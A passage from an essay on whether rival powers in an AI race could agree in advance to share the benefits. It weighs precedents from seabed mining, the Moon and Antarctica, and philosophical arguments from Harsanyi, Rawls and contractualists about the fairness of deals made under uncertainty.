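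*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) uses game theory to model the veil as a correlated strategy, in which the players act on a shared signal. Suppose two countries each gain 6 if either of them pays 4 to monitor a disease. Each would rather the other paid. If they cannot coordinate, each may pay only some of the time, and in the equilibrium where both do this, each averages a net gain of 2. If they agree to let a coin toss decide who pays, each averages 4.

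The country that loses the toss still has a reason to pay, because it gains 2 by paying and nothing if nobody monitors the disease. The winner of an AI race may have no such reason to keep its promise to share the benefits.

### Great expectations of the seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly about the metal-bearing lumps, called manganese nodules, that lie on much of the ocean floor. A British naval expedition had found them in 1873, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), and they contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Pardo quoted estimates that they held enough copper to last 6,000 years and enough nickel to last 150,000 at the rates of use in 1960. He thought an international agency could be earning $6 billion a year by 1975, leaving about $5 billion for poor countries.

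The 1970 declaration passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It said that no state could claim the seabed beyond national limits, that an international system would govern mining there, and that everyone should share the benefits, with particular attention to developing countries, but it contained no figures. The United States voted for it, and President Nixon had proposed that year that seabed miners pay royalties to help poor countries.

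States disagreed more than the near-unanimous vote suggested. A year earlier, the Assembly had asked them not to mine the area until the new system existed. That resolution passed by only 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, and most of the industrial countries that might soon have started mining voted against it.

These countries had good reason to think they would be first. An American company tested a nodule collector in the Atlantic in 1970. Over the next few years, companies from the United States, Canada, western Europe and Japan formed consortia, and in 1978 one of these raised several hundred tonnes of nodules from about five kilometres down in the Pacific. Most developing countries had no prospect of doing the same. A few also exported copper or cobalt mined on land, so they knew seabed mining could hurt them.

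### What the 1982 convention promised

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate. Part XI turned the principle of 1970 into detailed terms and set up the International Seabed Authority to apply them. A company that wanted to mine would have to propose an area big enough for two mines. The Authority would let the company have one half and keep the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run. Member states would lend or guarantee the money for the Enterprise's first mine. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it couldn't buy the equivalent elsewhere.

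Part XI also limited seabed output to protect mines on land. The ceiling depended on growth in world demand for nickel. If demand had grown by 100,000 tonnes in the five years before seabed mining began and by another 50,000 afterwards, seabed mines could have produced 100,000 tonnes plus 60% of the 50,000, or 130,000 tonnes in all.

Miners could pay a charge of 5% of the value of their metals for ten years and 12% after that. Alternatively, they could pay a lower charge plus a share of the net proceeds that began at 35% and could reach 70% for very profitable mines. They would also pay $1 million a year from the day they signed a contract, even if they had found nothing worth mining.

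Part XI set precise obligations that would fall on companies from about half a dozen countries, so everyone could see who would pay, and those countries could work out the cost. A rule like "the winner hands over half" is also precise, but it doesn't identify the payer before the race ends.

### Why the mining countries refused

President Reagan's government reviewed the draft in 1981 and asked for major changes. It objected to the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on production, and the lack of a secure place for the United States in the Authority's decisions. It also objected that a conference held 15 years after mining began could lead to amendments binding countries that had voted against them. In April 1982 the convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against and 17 countries abstaining. Britain and West Germany abstained and did not sign the convention,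 while France and Japan signed.

The United States lost less by refusing than the convention's supporters had hoped. Under the convention, maritime powers would get guaranteed passage for their ships through straits and coastal waters, and many developing countries expected a share of the seabed in return. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea, which it considered binding on all countries by custom. It could therefore claim much of what it wanted from the convention without accepting Part XI. An AI agreement that offered a leader other benefits in exchange for sharing would have the same weakness if the leader could get those benefits on its own.

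By 1982 the United States, West Germany, Britain, France and Japan had all passed their own seabed mining laws, so their companies could seek licences under national law instead.

### The terms of 1994

By 1990 metal prices had fallen, the consortia had largely stopped work, and nobody expected commercial mining for years. The UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal talks about Part XI. In November 1993 the convention got its sixtieth ratification, enough to bring it into force a year later, but almost all of the sixty were developing countries. They faced running and paying for the Authority without the countries that had the money and the technology. An agreement in July 1994 changed the terms before they took effect.

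| Subject | Terms of 1982 | Terms of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | Members owe it nothing, and it begins through joint ventures |
| Technology | Miners can be made to sell it | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or gets it from partners |
| Production | Ceiling based on nickel demand | No ceiling |
| Payments | Rates fixed in the convention | Rates to be decided later, in line with mining on land |
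| Amendments | Three quarters of members could eventually bind the rest | This power removed |
| Decisions | Larger role for the full membership | Major consumers or investors can block decisions in the Council |

The new terms passed by 121 votes to none. Germany, Britain and Japan joined within a few years. The United States, which had obtained most of what it asked for, signed the agreement, but the Senate never approved the convention. The 1994 terms had set aside a seat for the United States on the Authority's governing council. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Italy took a seat at the July 2026 elections on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States ever joined.

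The 1994 revision was partly a case of a leader rewriting an early deal. But the developing countries gave up income that nobody then expected for decades, and in return they got members who could pay for the Authority. By 1994 the value of the seabed had become clearer, and it seemed much lower. Industrial countries had refused strict terms while they still hoped to mine soon, and they accepted milder ones once mining looked remote. It is hard to know how much low expectations explain the change, because the Cold War had also ended and many governments had come to prefer markets to planning.

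### Still no mining rules

The 1994 agreement postponed the argument about money, which is still unsettled. The International Seabed Authority has had rules for exploring for nodules since 2000 but still has none for mining them. In July 2026 its council worked through a third revision of the draft mining rules. The Authority's *Further Revised Consolidated Text* (2026) contains new proposals on basic matters such as how to prevent monopolies and when to end a company's contract. Forty-six countries now want a moratorium or a precautionary pause on mining, mostly because so little is known about life on the deep seabed. Contractors have been spending far less on exploration than they projected, and they blame the lack of mining rules.

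The payment rules have become clearer. Wilde (2026) reports in *An equalization measure for deep-seabed mining in the Area* that countries have largely agreed that a seabed miner should pay about 43% of its lifetime profits to governments and the Authority together, because that is the average for mines on land. Most of the dispute was about tax exemptions. Every company needs a member state to sponsor it, and that state may decide not to tax it. In Wilde's example, the Authority collects $3.7 billion in royalties over the life of a mine, and a sponsor that charges 25% tax collects $2.6 billion. If those two amounts make up 43% of the profits, a full tax exemption would reduce the miner's rate to about 25%.

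Under the proposed solution, a miner would owe the Authority 25% of its profit, minus whatever it has paid its sponsor. A company with $100 million in profit would owe the Authority $10 million if it had already paid its sponsor $15 million in tax, and the full $25 million if it had paid none. The Authority's working group reached consensus on this form in July 2025, but the royalty rates are still undecided. An AI agreement would need something similar, because a government that owed a share of its companies' profits could tax them less or help them report smaller profits.

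How to divide the money has had even less attention. The Authority's finance committee published its first draft framework only in 2024, according to *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*. Instead of payments to each country, the committee is now considering a common heritage fund, which might pay for research and training. Revenue would first cover the Authority's costs and compensate developing countries that lose sales from mines on land.

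There may be little money left over. At the July meeting, the campaign group Oceans North cited an economic model in which mines on land lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed production, far more than the Authority would receive that year. The Authority is nowhere near raising the $5 billion a year that Pardo forecast. It proposed a budget of $30.7 million for 2027 and 2028, and 49 of its members were at least two years behind with their contributions.

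### American licences outside the Authority

In April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, including for areas that no country owns. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary. Leticia Carvalho, who heads the Authority, had already warned that unilateral mining would violate international law. But American governments have long held that seabed mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas and that countries outside the convention do not need the Authority's permission.

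The United States told the Authority in July 2026 that it had not yet approved any applications. By the end of September it had certified The Metals Company's exploration application, an intermediate step, and conservation groups had sued over the certification, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company says it expects a decision on both exploration and commercial mining by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

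Other companies have followed. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the richest known nodule field, companies have applied for or received American rights to an area about half the size of the one the Authority has set aside for mining, according to Mongabay's *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas now rival the area* (2026). This comparison makes the American system look stronger than it is, since an application costs little. Nobody has yet applied to the Authority for permission to mine, and no one mines the seabed on a commercial scale anywhere, as The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) points out.

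Some of the American applications overlap with areas reserved for the Enterprise, covering about 80,000 square kilometres of them, roughly the size of Scotland. These reserved areas are the only part of the original bargain that anyone has delivered. Companies did explore two sites and give one up. Receiving a benefit in advance would normally protect the recipient, but here the recipient got only a right on paper, which is worthless if the strongest countries ignore it. AI rivals that divided up the solar system before anyone could reach it would also hold only rights on paper.

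The Metals Company also still participates in the Authority's system through two subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, that hold exploration contracts. Greenpeace argues that data collected under those contracts went into the American applications. When the Authority opened an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations, the subsidiaries took the Authority to the Law of the Sea tribunal in Hamburg. This case and a parallel one are the first disputes of this kind that the tribunal's seabed chamber has heard, according to *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

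On July 18, 2026 the chamber told the Authority to give both companies more information about the inquiry, without deciding who was right. Two days later the Authority's council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract, though many delegates insisted that this settled nothing about the company's conduct. Still, a company whose parent is trying to mine outside the system has so far kept its rights inside it. The members could not agree on whether to ask the tribunal for an opinion on unilateral mining, and put the question off until 2027.

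The United States never ratified an agreement to share seabed revenue, so it is not breaking a promise. It is a strong country that stayed out even after winning concessions, then acted alone when it began to want the metals more. The 2025 order was meant to secure supplies of important minerals and reduce dependence on other countries, often rivals. The seabed case is a warning that an AI agreement has to include the eventual winner, because otherwise it would bind only countries that had nothing to hand over.

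### The Moon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 comes closest to an agreement between rivals who did not know which would win. The United States and the Soviet Union were racing to put people on the Moon. Each had landed a robotic probe there in 1966, and neither knew how close the other was to landing a crew. They agreed that no country could claim any part of space or any celestial body, and that they would explore "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". The race was still open when they signed on January 27, and a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three American astronauts that same day.

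The United States landed the first people on the Moon in July 1969 and kept to the rule against claiming territory there. Its astronauts planted a flag, and Congress stated in a law that the flag was not a claim of sovereignty. The winner of the race honoured an early agreement, but this was easy to do because the United States had no use for lunar territory and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons with which to respond to a serious breach.

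The treaty did not specify what anyone would owe for using the Moon's resources. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to fill that gap with the idea from the seabed talks. Under the agreement, the resources of the Moon and the rest of the solar system beyond Earth are the common heritage of mankind, and its members must set up a system for sharing them once exploitation "is about to become feasible". The benefits would go especially to developing countries, but also to countries that had contributed to exploration.

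By 1979 only the United States had landed people on the Moon, and only it and the Soviet Union had brought samples back. Both countries let the Moon Agreement pass by consensus at the UN that year, but neither joined it. American space enthusiasts lobbied the Senate against it, partly because they feared a repeat of the seabed mining rules in Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024, leaving 17 members, none of which has launched people into space by itself.

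A 2015 American law allows citizens to own what they extract in space. The United States has also promoted the Artemis Accords since 2020, a set of principles under which extraction does not necessarily amount to claiming territory. More than 50 countries have signed them. The countries most likely to mine the Moon have therefore kept the ban on owning land there, but interpreted it to let them own the ore they extract.

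### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union claimed nothing, recognised nobody else's claim, and reserved the right to make their own. In 1959 these nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty, which leaves the claims unsettled. Under Article IV, no member gives up its claim, no member has to recognise another's, and nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. The treaty also bans military bases and lets members inspect each other's stations.

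The parties to the Antarctic Treaty knew who had claims and which two countries could most easily put people and equipment on the ice. But they did not know what the continent was worth, and each could protect itself against a costly contest by agreeing to a standstill on claims.

Since 1991, 30 years after the Antarctic Treaty came into force, any of its main members has been able to call a conference to review it, but none has. Moorhouse mentions this precedent for revisiting an AI deal, but the treaty did not expire in 1991 and stays in force unless its members change it. A member can leave if a change it supported at a review fails to take effect within two years, but it must first propose the change openly.

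Minerals were the main test of the Antarctic Treaty. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, its members began to worry about what would happen if someone found oil or ore in Antarctica. In 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls, but Australia and France refused to ratify it the next year, and it never took effect. In 1991 the members signed a protocol that bans all mineral activity except research.

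The protocol took effect in 1998, and from 2048 any of the main members can ask for a conference to review the ban on mining. Lifting the ban would require broad agreement and a binding system for regulating mining. The United States insisted that countries be able to withdraw if an approved amendment is held up for years.

Members of the Antarctic Treaty adopted the mining ban when they knew of no deposits worth mining, and mining there would still be extremely expensive. Between 1959 and 1991, they learned mostly about the dangers to the environment, which gave many of them a common reason to forbid mining.

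### Who was behind the veil

| Agreement | Did the parties know who was favoured? | Main promise | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica, 1959 | Partly | Leave claims as they are | In force, with a mining ban added |
| Outer space, 1967 | Not as between the two superpowers | Nobody may own territory | In force, though its meaning for mining is disputed |
| Seabed, 1970 and 1982 | Yes | Share revenue, sites and technology | Terms rewritten in 1994, no revenue shared |
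| The Moon, 1979 | Yes | Negotiate a sharing system later | No leading space power joined |

Young's veil of uncertainty was therefore thin where countries promised to share wealth. Governments negotiating about the seabed did not know when mining would begin or what it would earn, but they knew whose companies would do it. They were mainly uncertain about how much mining would earn in total, and that kind of uncertainty gives similar countries no reason to insure each other. Developing countries asked for a share because they expected to lose, while the mining countries expected to win and so had little to gain from promising to pay.

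A defender of Young could reply that forecasts of winners were poor over the longer run. The consortia of the 1970s never mined anything. China, barely involved in the early testing, is now a major seabed contractor and one of the Authority's strongest supporters, while the firm most eager to use American law is Canadian. If the governments of 1982 had foreseen this, some might have chosen differently. But they acted on what they believed at the time, and uncertainty they didn't recognize couldn't have made them cautious.

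In AI, the two leading American companies are less certain of their future positions than the seabed negotiators were. The level of uncertainty for the United States and China is somewhere in between. Like most developing countries in 1970, countries without a leading AI developer have a moral claim to a share of the benefits but little to offer in return.

### Freezing claims and promising payments

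The agreements that banned countries from making claims have lasted, while those that promised to share wealth have not paid out. One reason is that a country can obey a ban on claims by doing nothing. Payments require an institution, a formula, a way of auditing profits and a list of recipients, and governments can disagree about each of these for decades. It is also easier to detect a country annexing part of Antarctica than one understating a mine's profits.

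The same difference may exist within the law of the sea. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the convention's duties to prevent pollution can be separated from what he calls the "allocative bargain" of Part XI. He argues that duties of prevention and prior environmental assessment bind the United States under customary law, even though it never joined the convention, because its own conduct supports them and it is a party to an older treaty on the high seas. If he is right, a country that refuses to share the proceeds of seabed mining may still have to limit the damage it does. Among rivals in AI, rules against dangerous conduct might likewise outlast a promise to divide profits.

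But freezing ownership claims does not protect countries that fall behind. If nobody may own the Moon and everybody may use it, the country with the best spacecraft will get most of the benefit. The same would happen with the resources of the solar system if one country had far more capable AI than the rest. Antarctica's mining ban goes further and protects weaker members by stopping everyone, including the strongest country, from extracting the resources. A similar ban would be a poor way to share the gains from AI, because there would be no gains to share, but it could give countries more time to agree on resources in space that nobody needs yet.

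Countries have also never been much tempted to break a freeze, because nobody could have made money from Antarctic oil or lunar ore at any time since the treaties were signed. The seabed may soon be the first of these places where a strong country thinks it can make money, and that country is already licensing mining outside the international rules.

Five agreements are too few to establish that freezes last and promises to share wealth fail. We can count the Moon Agreement and the 1982 seabed terms as failures, and the Outer Space Treaty, the Antarctic Treaty and the 1991 mining ban as successes. If two of the five had failed by chance, there would still be a one in ten probability that they were the two that promised to share wealth. The cases are also not independent. The same few governments negotiated all five, the Moon Agreement copied its central idea from the seabed talks, and American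 opponents used some of the same arguments against the Moon Agreement and the seabed terms.

They also leave out the situation that matters most for AI. None of the five was a promise of large payments between two rivals who were each unsure of winning, and none has faced a member strong enough to ignore all the others at once. We cannot learn from the seabed's history whether the United States of 1970 would have accepted Part XI if it had thought the Soviet Union was just as likely to mine first.

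## Whether terms accepted under uncertainty are fair to those who lose

If an early sharing agreement holds, the winner has to hand over wealth it could have kept, and a country that accepted a small share because it was behind has to live on that share. Either may feel cheated. Moorhouse's answer in the Forethought paper is that such deals improve everyone's prospects by their own lights and hurt nobody else. His argument has four premises:

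1. Each party preferred the deal to racing, given what it knew.
2. Each party agreed to the deal.
3. The deal harmed nobody else.
4. People who agree to something that improves their prospects cannot complain about how it turns out.

If all four are true, nobody can complain about the result. The argument relies on the Pareto principle, that society should respect unanimous preferences. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that this principle has an ex ante version and an ex post version, and rivals who all agree before the race will not all agree afterwards.

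### How Harsanyi and Rawls would choose

Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 builds a complete rule for judging society out of respect for people's prospects. Suppose everyone ranks risky options by expected utility, and an impartial observer does the same for society as a whole. Suppose also that the observer follows people's preferences whenever they are unanimous. The observer must then value every option by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

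a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility and a₁ is the weight the observer gives it. The observer can still favour equal wealth, because people are usually risk-averse, but can't give equality any further importance. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. Mongin and Pivato warn that it does not extend well to people who form their own probabilities, as overconfident rivals do.

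Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued for giving everyone's utility equal weight by imagining someone with the same chance of being each member of society. That person would choose whatever gave the highest average utility. Rawls instead expected people behind the veil of ignorance to use maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

The two rules can favour different sharing agreements. Suppose an even split requires strict limits on growth that greatly reduce the total, while an uneven split does not. The utilities in this table are logarithmic, as in Moorhouse's model.

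| Arrangement | Winner's units | Loser's units | Average utility | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Even split with growth limits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Uneven split without limits | 9,000 | 900 | 3.45 | 2.95 |

Harsanyi's rule selects the uneven split, while maximin selects the even one, which gives the loser 100 more units and the winner 8,000 fewer. Both rules rank either kind of sharing above none. But Harsanyi's rule favors sharing only because the parties are cautious. If utility were proportional to resources, average utility would be highest with no sharing.

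Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational. Someone in New York who followed it would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one at home, because the flight might crash. Rawls agreed that maximin is a bad rule for most decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thought it was reasonable when people have little basis for estimating the odds, can live with the guaranteed minimum and care little about getting more, and every alternative could lead to an outcome they could not accept. He later said the first of these conditions mattered least.

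The choice between racing and sharing nearly meets Rawls's conditions, since the loser of a race would be left with almost nothing. The choice between the two splits does not, because 900 units is ninety times what each country has today. His conditions therefore give him little reason to insist on the even split.

Some rules fall between Harsanyi's, which gives the loser's position half the weight, and maximin, which gives it all the weight. *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness* (Chung, 2022) describes Lara Buchak's proposal that people behind the veil should give extra weight to the worse positions without ignoring the better ones. In the table, the even split comes out ahead only if the loser's position gets more than about 95% of the weight.

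### A fair chance and a fair result

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's approach leaves out the value of a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate this with two patients who need the same kidney. Only one can have it, but it seems better if the other had a fair chance of getting it. Suppose the kidney is worth 4 to whoever receives it, and a doctor can either give it to Ann or toss a coin between Ann and Bob. The total is 4 either way, so Harsanyi's observer has no preference, but most people would want the doctor to toss the coin.

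The philosopher John Broome replied that we can count the unfairness as part of Bob's utility. If being denied a chance is bad for Bob, he does worse when the doctor simply chooses Ann, and the observer then has a reason to prefer the coin.

On Diamond's view, a race with even odds is fair in one respect, because each side has a chance to win. But people hold lotteries for kidneys because kidneys can't be divided. Rivals in an AI race could divide most of what it would produce, so they don't need a lottery to treat each other fairly.

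If a coin toss is fairer than simply giving Ann the kidney, the doctor seems to have the same reason to toss again after Ann wins. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered that a decision can depend on the past, so the doctor need not toss again once Bob has had his chance.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, worked out which rules avoid such conflicts. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Ann or Bob can use a prize. The winner can keep the prize, which is worth 4 to them and leaves the other with 0, or divide it, which wastes some of it and gives each 1.8.

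In a simple example, two people toss a fair coin for a prize worth 4, which shrinks to 3.6 if they divide it equally. An egalitarian who chooses before the toss will let the winner keep everything, because each person then expects 2 on average instead of 1.8. After the toss, the same egalitarian will want to divide the prize, because one person has 4 and the other has 0. A utilitarian will leave it with the winner both times, because 4 is more than 3.6.

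Myerson proved that a rule must be utilitarian if it never selects an option when another would make everyone better off, and gives the same result whether people apply it before or after the uncertainty ends. He then considered a weaker condition, that nobody should expect to gain by waiting. This condition and a standard requirement that unchosen options should not affect the choice allow both egalitarian and utilitarian rules. The egalitarian in the example meets the weaker condition, since Ann and Bob each expect 2 from deciding early and 1.8 from deciding late.

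In Moorhouse's main example, an even split has the higher total utility, 7.4 compared with 4, both before and after the race. A utilitarian who recommended the split beforehand therefore has no reason to side with a winner who wants to cancel it.

### Should we look at the final outcome?

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argued that unanimous preferences deserve less respect when they depend on ignorance. He compared a coin toss that gives one person 4 and the other 0 with a guaranteed 2 for each. Both people may be indifferent between the two. But an observer already knows that the toss will leave one of them with nothing, just not which one. If the two people knew the result, one would prefer the toss and the other the guarantee.

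Fleurbaey's numbers match those in Moorhouse's race, where winning has a utility of 4, losing has a utility of 0, and a guaranteed 100 units has a utility of 2. At even odds, each country is therefore indifferent between racing and taking the guarantee, but an observer who cares about the final distribution can prefer the guarantee.

To make such comparisons, Fleurbaey finds, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. He then averages these levels across outcomes. One version of his measure finds each level by averaging the square roots of people's utilities and squaring the result. For utilities of 4 and 0, this gives ((2 + 0) ÷ 2)² = 1. A utility of 1 corresponds to 10 units, which is what each country has today.

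This observer would therefore rather give each country a guaranteed 11 units than let them race, although both countries would choose the race. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) describe the problem as a choice between paternalism and irrationality for anyone who wants more equality than Harsanyi's theorem allows. The paternalistic option is to overrule both countries, and the irrational one is to equalise only people's prospects. Fleurbaey's example is a change in the climate that will help one part of the world and badly hurt another, though nobody knows which part will be hurt. If nobody's expected well-being falls, someone who looks only at prospects will call the change harmless while knowing that the result will be worse.

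His measure subtracts nothing for risks that people share. If a coin toss gives both people 4 or both 0, its value on this measure is 2, which is also what it is worth to each of them. So on this view a contest for supremacy is worse than equal uncertainty about how much AI will produce.

The measure can also give strange results. If Ann alone takes a gamble with equal chances of 4 and 0, while Bob is sure to get 2, the square-root version rejects her gamble even though it does not affect Bob. Fleurbaey recognises that the same problem applies to the dead, whose well-being is also fixed. A judgement about future risks could therefore depend on how well off people were centuries ago.

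### What each person could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up benefits across people. In his theory, contractualism, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Contractualists disagree about whether a person's complaint should depend on the risk they faced or on what happened to them.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) presents an example by Johann Frick in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick would use it, because he could tell every family that it was best for their child. Someone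 who judges by outcomes would use the first, because the second would kill about 1,000 children, each of whom would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally took this view but later changed his mind, crediting Frick.

Rüger thinks Frick's approach allows the kind of sacrifice that contractualism was meant to rule out. In one example, a villain holds 26 hostages in boxes and will either kill the one in the last box or slightly disfigure the other 25, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see who is in the last box, contractualists will save that person. If nobody can see, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. Each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain kills that person and 9.52 if he disfigures the others, so Frick's approach permits the killing. Rüger finds it hard to believe that hiding who is in the last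 box could make this difference.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a person's complaint about a loss if the loss was objectively uncertain, but not if people merely didn't know who would lose. This matters for AI because one lab might already have a hidden model that will win the race. Outsiders could still put that lab's chance of winning at 50%, but its rival would already be certain to lose, so the proposal would not discount the rival's complaint.

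The two kinds of contractualist can still agree about an even split. Each country expects a utility of 3.7 from sharing and 2 from racing. Once the race is over, sharing lowers the winner's utility by 0.3, while not sharing would lower the loser's by 3.7, so the loser has by far the stronger complaint.

They disagree more about what the loser is owed when the benefits of the race aren't shared. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that if we judge a risk only by people's prospects before the outcome is known, we can't explain why those harmed by an acceptable risk should be compensated. If that is right, premise 4 has a serious weakness, because someone can agree to a risk without giving up a claim to help.

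### From an imaginary veil to a real one

Rawls wanted the veil to remove bargaining power. He complained that people in John Locke's social contract know their circumstances, so the rich and powerful can use their "threat advantage" to get better terms. People behind Rawls's veil do not know their wealth, talents, values or even their society's history. The United States and China are behind only a partial veil, and Moorhouse accepts that the analogy is imperfect. He expects deals to serve general welfare better when the parties' ignorance is more symmetrical.

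In Moorhouse's model, a country with a 10% chance of winning would accept a quarter of what it has today, but only because the alternative is a race that the stronger country is partly responsible for. Accepting doesn't make the terms fair, just as handing a mugger your wallet to avoid being hurt doesn't make the robbery fair. This objection applies to the terms rather than to sharing itself. If the two countries divided the surplus equally, the weaker one would get about 3,011 units.

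A partial veil weakens Harsanyi's argument more than Rawls's. Harsanyi assumes that each person has an equal chance of ending up in every position, which is false when the odds are 90 to 10. Rawls's main reasons for caution still apply to a country that knows its odds but would find losing intolerable.

Governments also sign on behalf of people who never agreed to the terms. An even split between the United States and China would give each American about four times as much as each Chinese citizen, because China has about four times as many people. Someone with an equal chance of being any citizen of either country would prefer to divide the benefits by population, with about 80% going to China, but the American government is very unlikely to accept that.

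The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called a loss bad option luck if it came from a gamble the person could have declined, and bad brute luck if it didn't. *Egalitarianism, option luck* notes that he thought the difference might be a matter of degree. A government that races to lead in AI and loses has had bad option luck, but the loss is brute luck for most of its citizens and all of their grandchildren, so they have a stronger claim to help than their leaders do.

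Rawls treated the people behind the veil of ignorance as trustees for others, including their descendants. He later suggested that they should choose principles they would want earlier generations to have followed. A government could apply this test by asking whether it would be content to live under a similar deal signed by its predecessors a century ago.

About four fifths of the world's people live outside both countries, so premise 3 is also doubtful. If one rival was certain to take everything, dividing the same resources between two would leave outsiders no worse off. But if the race might have ended with no country dominant, a treaty that gave everything to two governments could leave the rest of the world much worse off. The rivals could avoid this by reserving a share for other countries.

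### The winner's complaint

Rawls argued that cautious choices are easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi replied that anyone except the worst-off could reasonably complain if an ancestor had given the worst-off too much priority. Under the growth limits in the table, for example, the winner's descendants would have 1,000 units instead of 9,000 so that the loser's could have 1,000 instead of 900. The winner's descendants would have a much weaker complaint if sharing did not reduce the total.

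Rawls's answer, as Chung explains, was that people who do well depend on everyone else's cooperation, and that their advantages already compensate them. This argument works less well for a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. That country could still owe its rival something if the rival kept the agreement by racing less hard or by leaving the country alone while it was vulnerable.

The winner might also argue that it deserves a larger share because it did most of the work. But if the agreement was meant to discourage racing, extra effort to finish first is a poor reason for extra reward. Extra work on safety is a better reason, and the parties could agree in advance to pay for it.

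The winner has the strongest complaint about sharing if the other country deceived it. Suppose a country discovered that its research had failed, hid this, and then agreed to split the benefits evenly with a rival that thought they were equally likely to win. The rival would be like an insurer who unknowingly sold a policy on a house that had already burned down. Neither country owes the other all its secrets, but one that lied about its position to get the deal has a weak claim to its share.

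### Committing before people are wise enough

Even honest parties may not understand what they are giving up. Moorhouse distinguishes regret over a mistake from regret over a reasonable choice, such as buying insurance and never needing it. Someone who sells a claim to future resources because they can't imagine a use for them may later see that their reasoning was bad from the start. Societies stop children from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts to protect them from such mistakes.

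In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich. The sellers agreed to each sale and presumably thought it would help them, which is a reason to doubt that agreement alone makes a result fair.

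The danger is greatest for wagers between individuals, which Moorhouse also wants to allow. In one of his examples, Ava and Ben will each have 50 units of resources. There is a 10% chance that a particular moral theory turns out to be right, and Ava thinks resources would then do 100 times as much good. Ben agrees to give her all 50 of his units if the theory is right, in exchange for 6 of hers if it is not.

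| Outcome | Chance | Ava's units | Ben's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory is right | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| The theory is wrong | 90% | 44 | 56 |

Both agreed to the trade, which raises Ben's average from 50 units to 50.4 and nearly doubles the good that Ava expects to do. But for a gain of less than 1%, Ben has accepted a 10% chance of having nothing, perhaps for ever if AI has made it impossible to earn a living. Moorhouse defends such wagers on the grounds that they give more influence to people who act on moral views that prove correct. That is a benefit, but Ben could still end up destitute because he misjudged one trade.

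Moorhouse suggests several guardrails. People might have to pass a test of understanding before signing. A court or an agreed AI system could void a deal that was clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time. Society could also cap the share of future resources anyone may stake, for example at 10%. At the same price, Ben could then sell only 5 units for 0.6, and would end up with at least 45. The cap seems the most reliable of the three because it doesn't require anyone to judge who is wise.

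These guardrails fit a sharing agreement less well. If each country could pledge only 10% of its winnings, the loser would get about 1,000 units instead of 5,000. At even odds, each side would value the deal at about 3,000 units instead of 5,000, so a cap meant to prevent ruin would leave the loser less protected from it. A broad power to void the deal would be worse, because the winner could escape by claiming that it had made a mistake. No one can set an examination for a government, but publishing the terms and putting them to a legislature would expose some errors.

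Most of the objections to outcomes therefore count against Ben's wager and favour an even split. The wager makes the final distribution more unequal and could leave someone with nothing, while the split guarantees each side a large share. Rawls's point about choices people cannot repeat also favours the split. He argued that even someone who enjoys taking risks should protect their starting position, because they will need it to take risks later.

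Unequal bargaining power and missing consent are problems for both. A sharing agreement could also end up like the Russian privatisation if a country in a financial crisis sold its future share for cash. The parties could forbid such sales for the first few decades.

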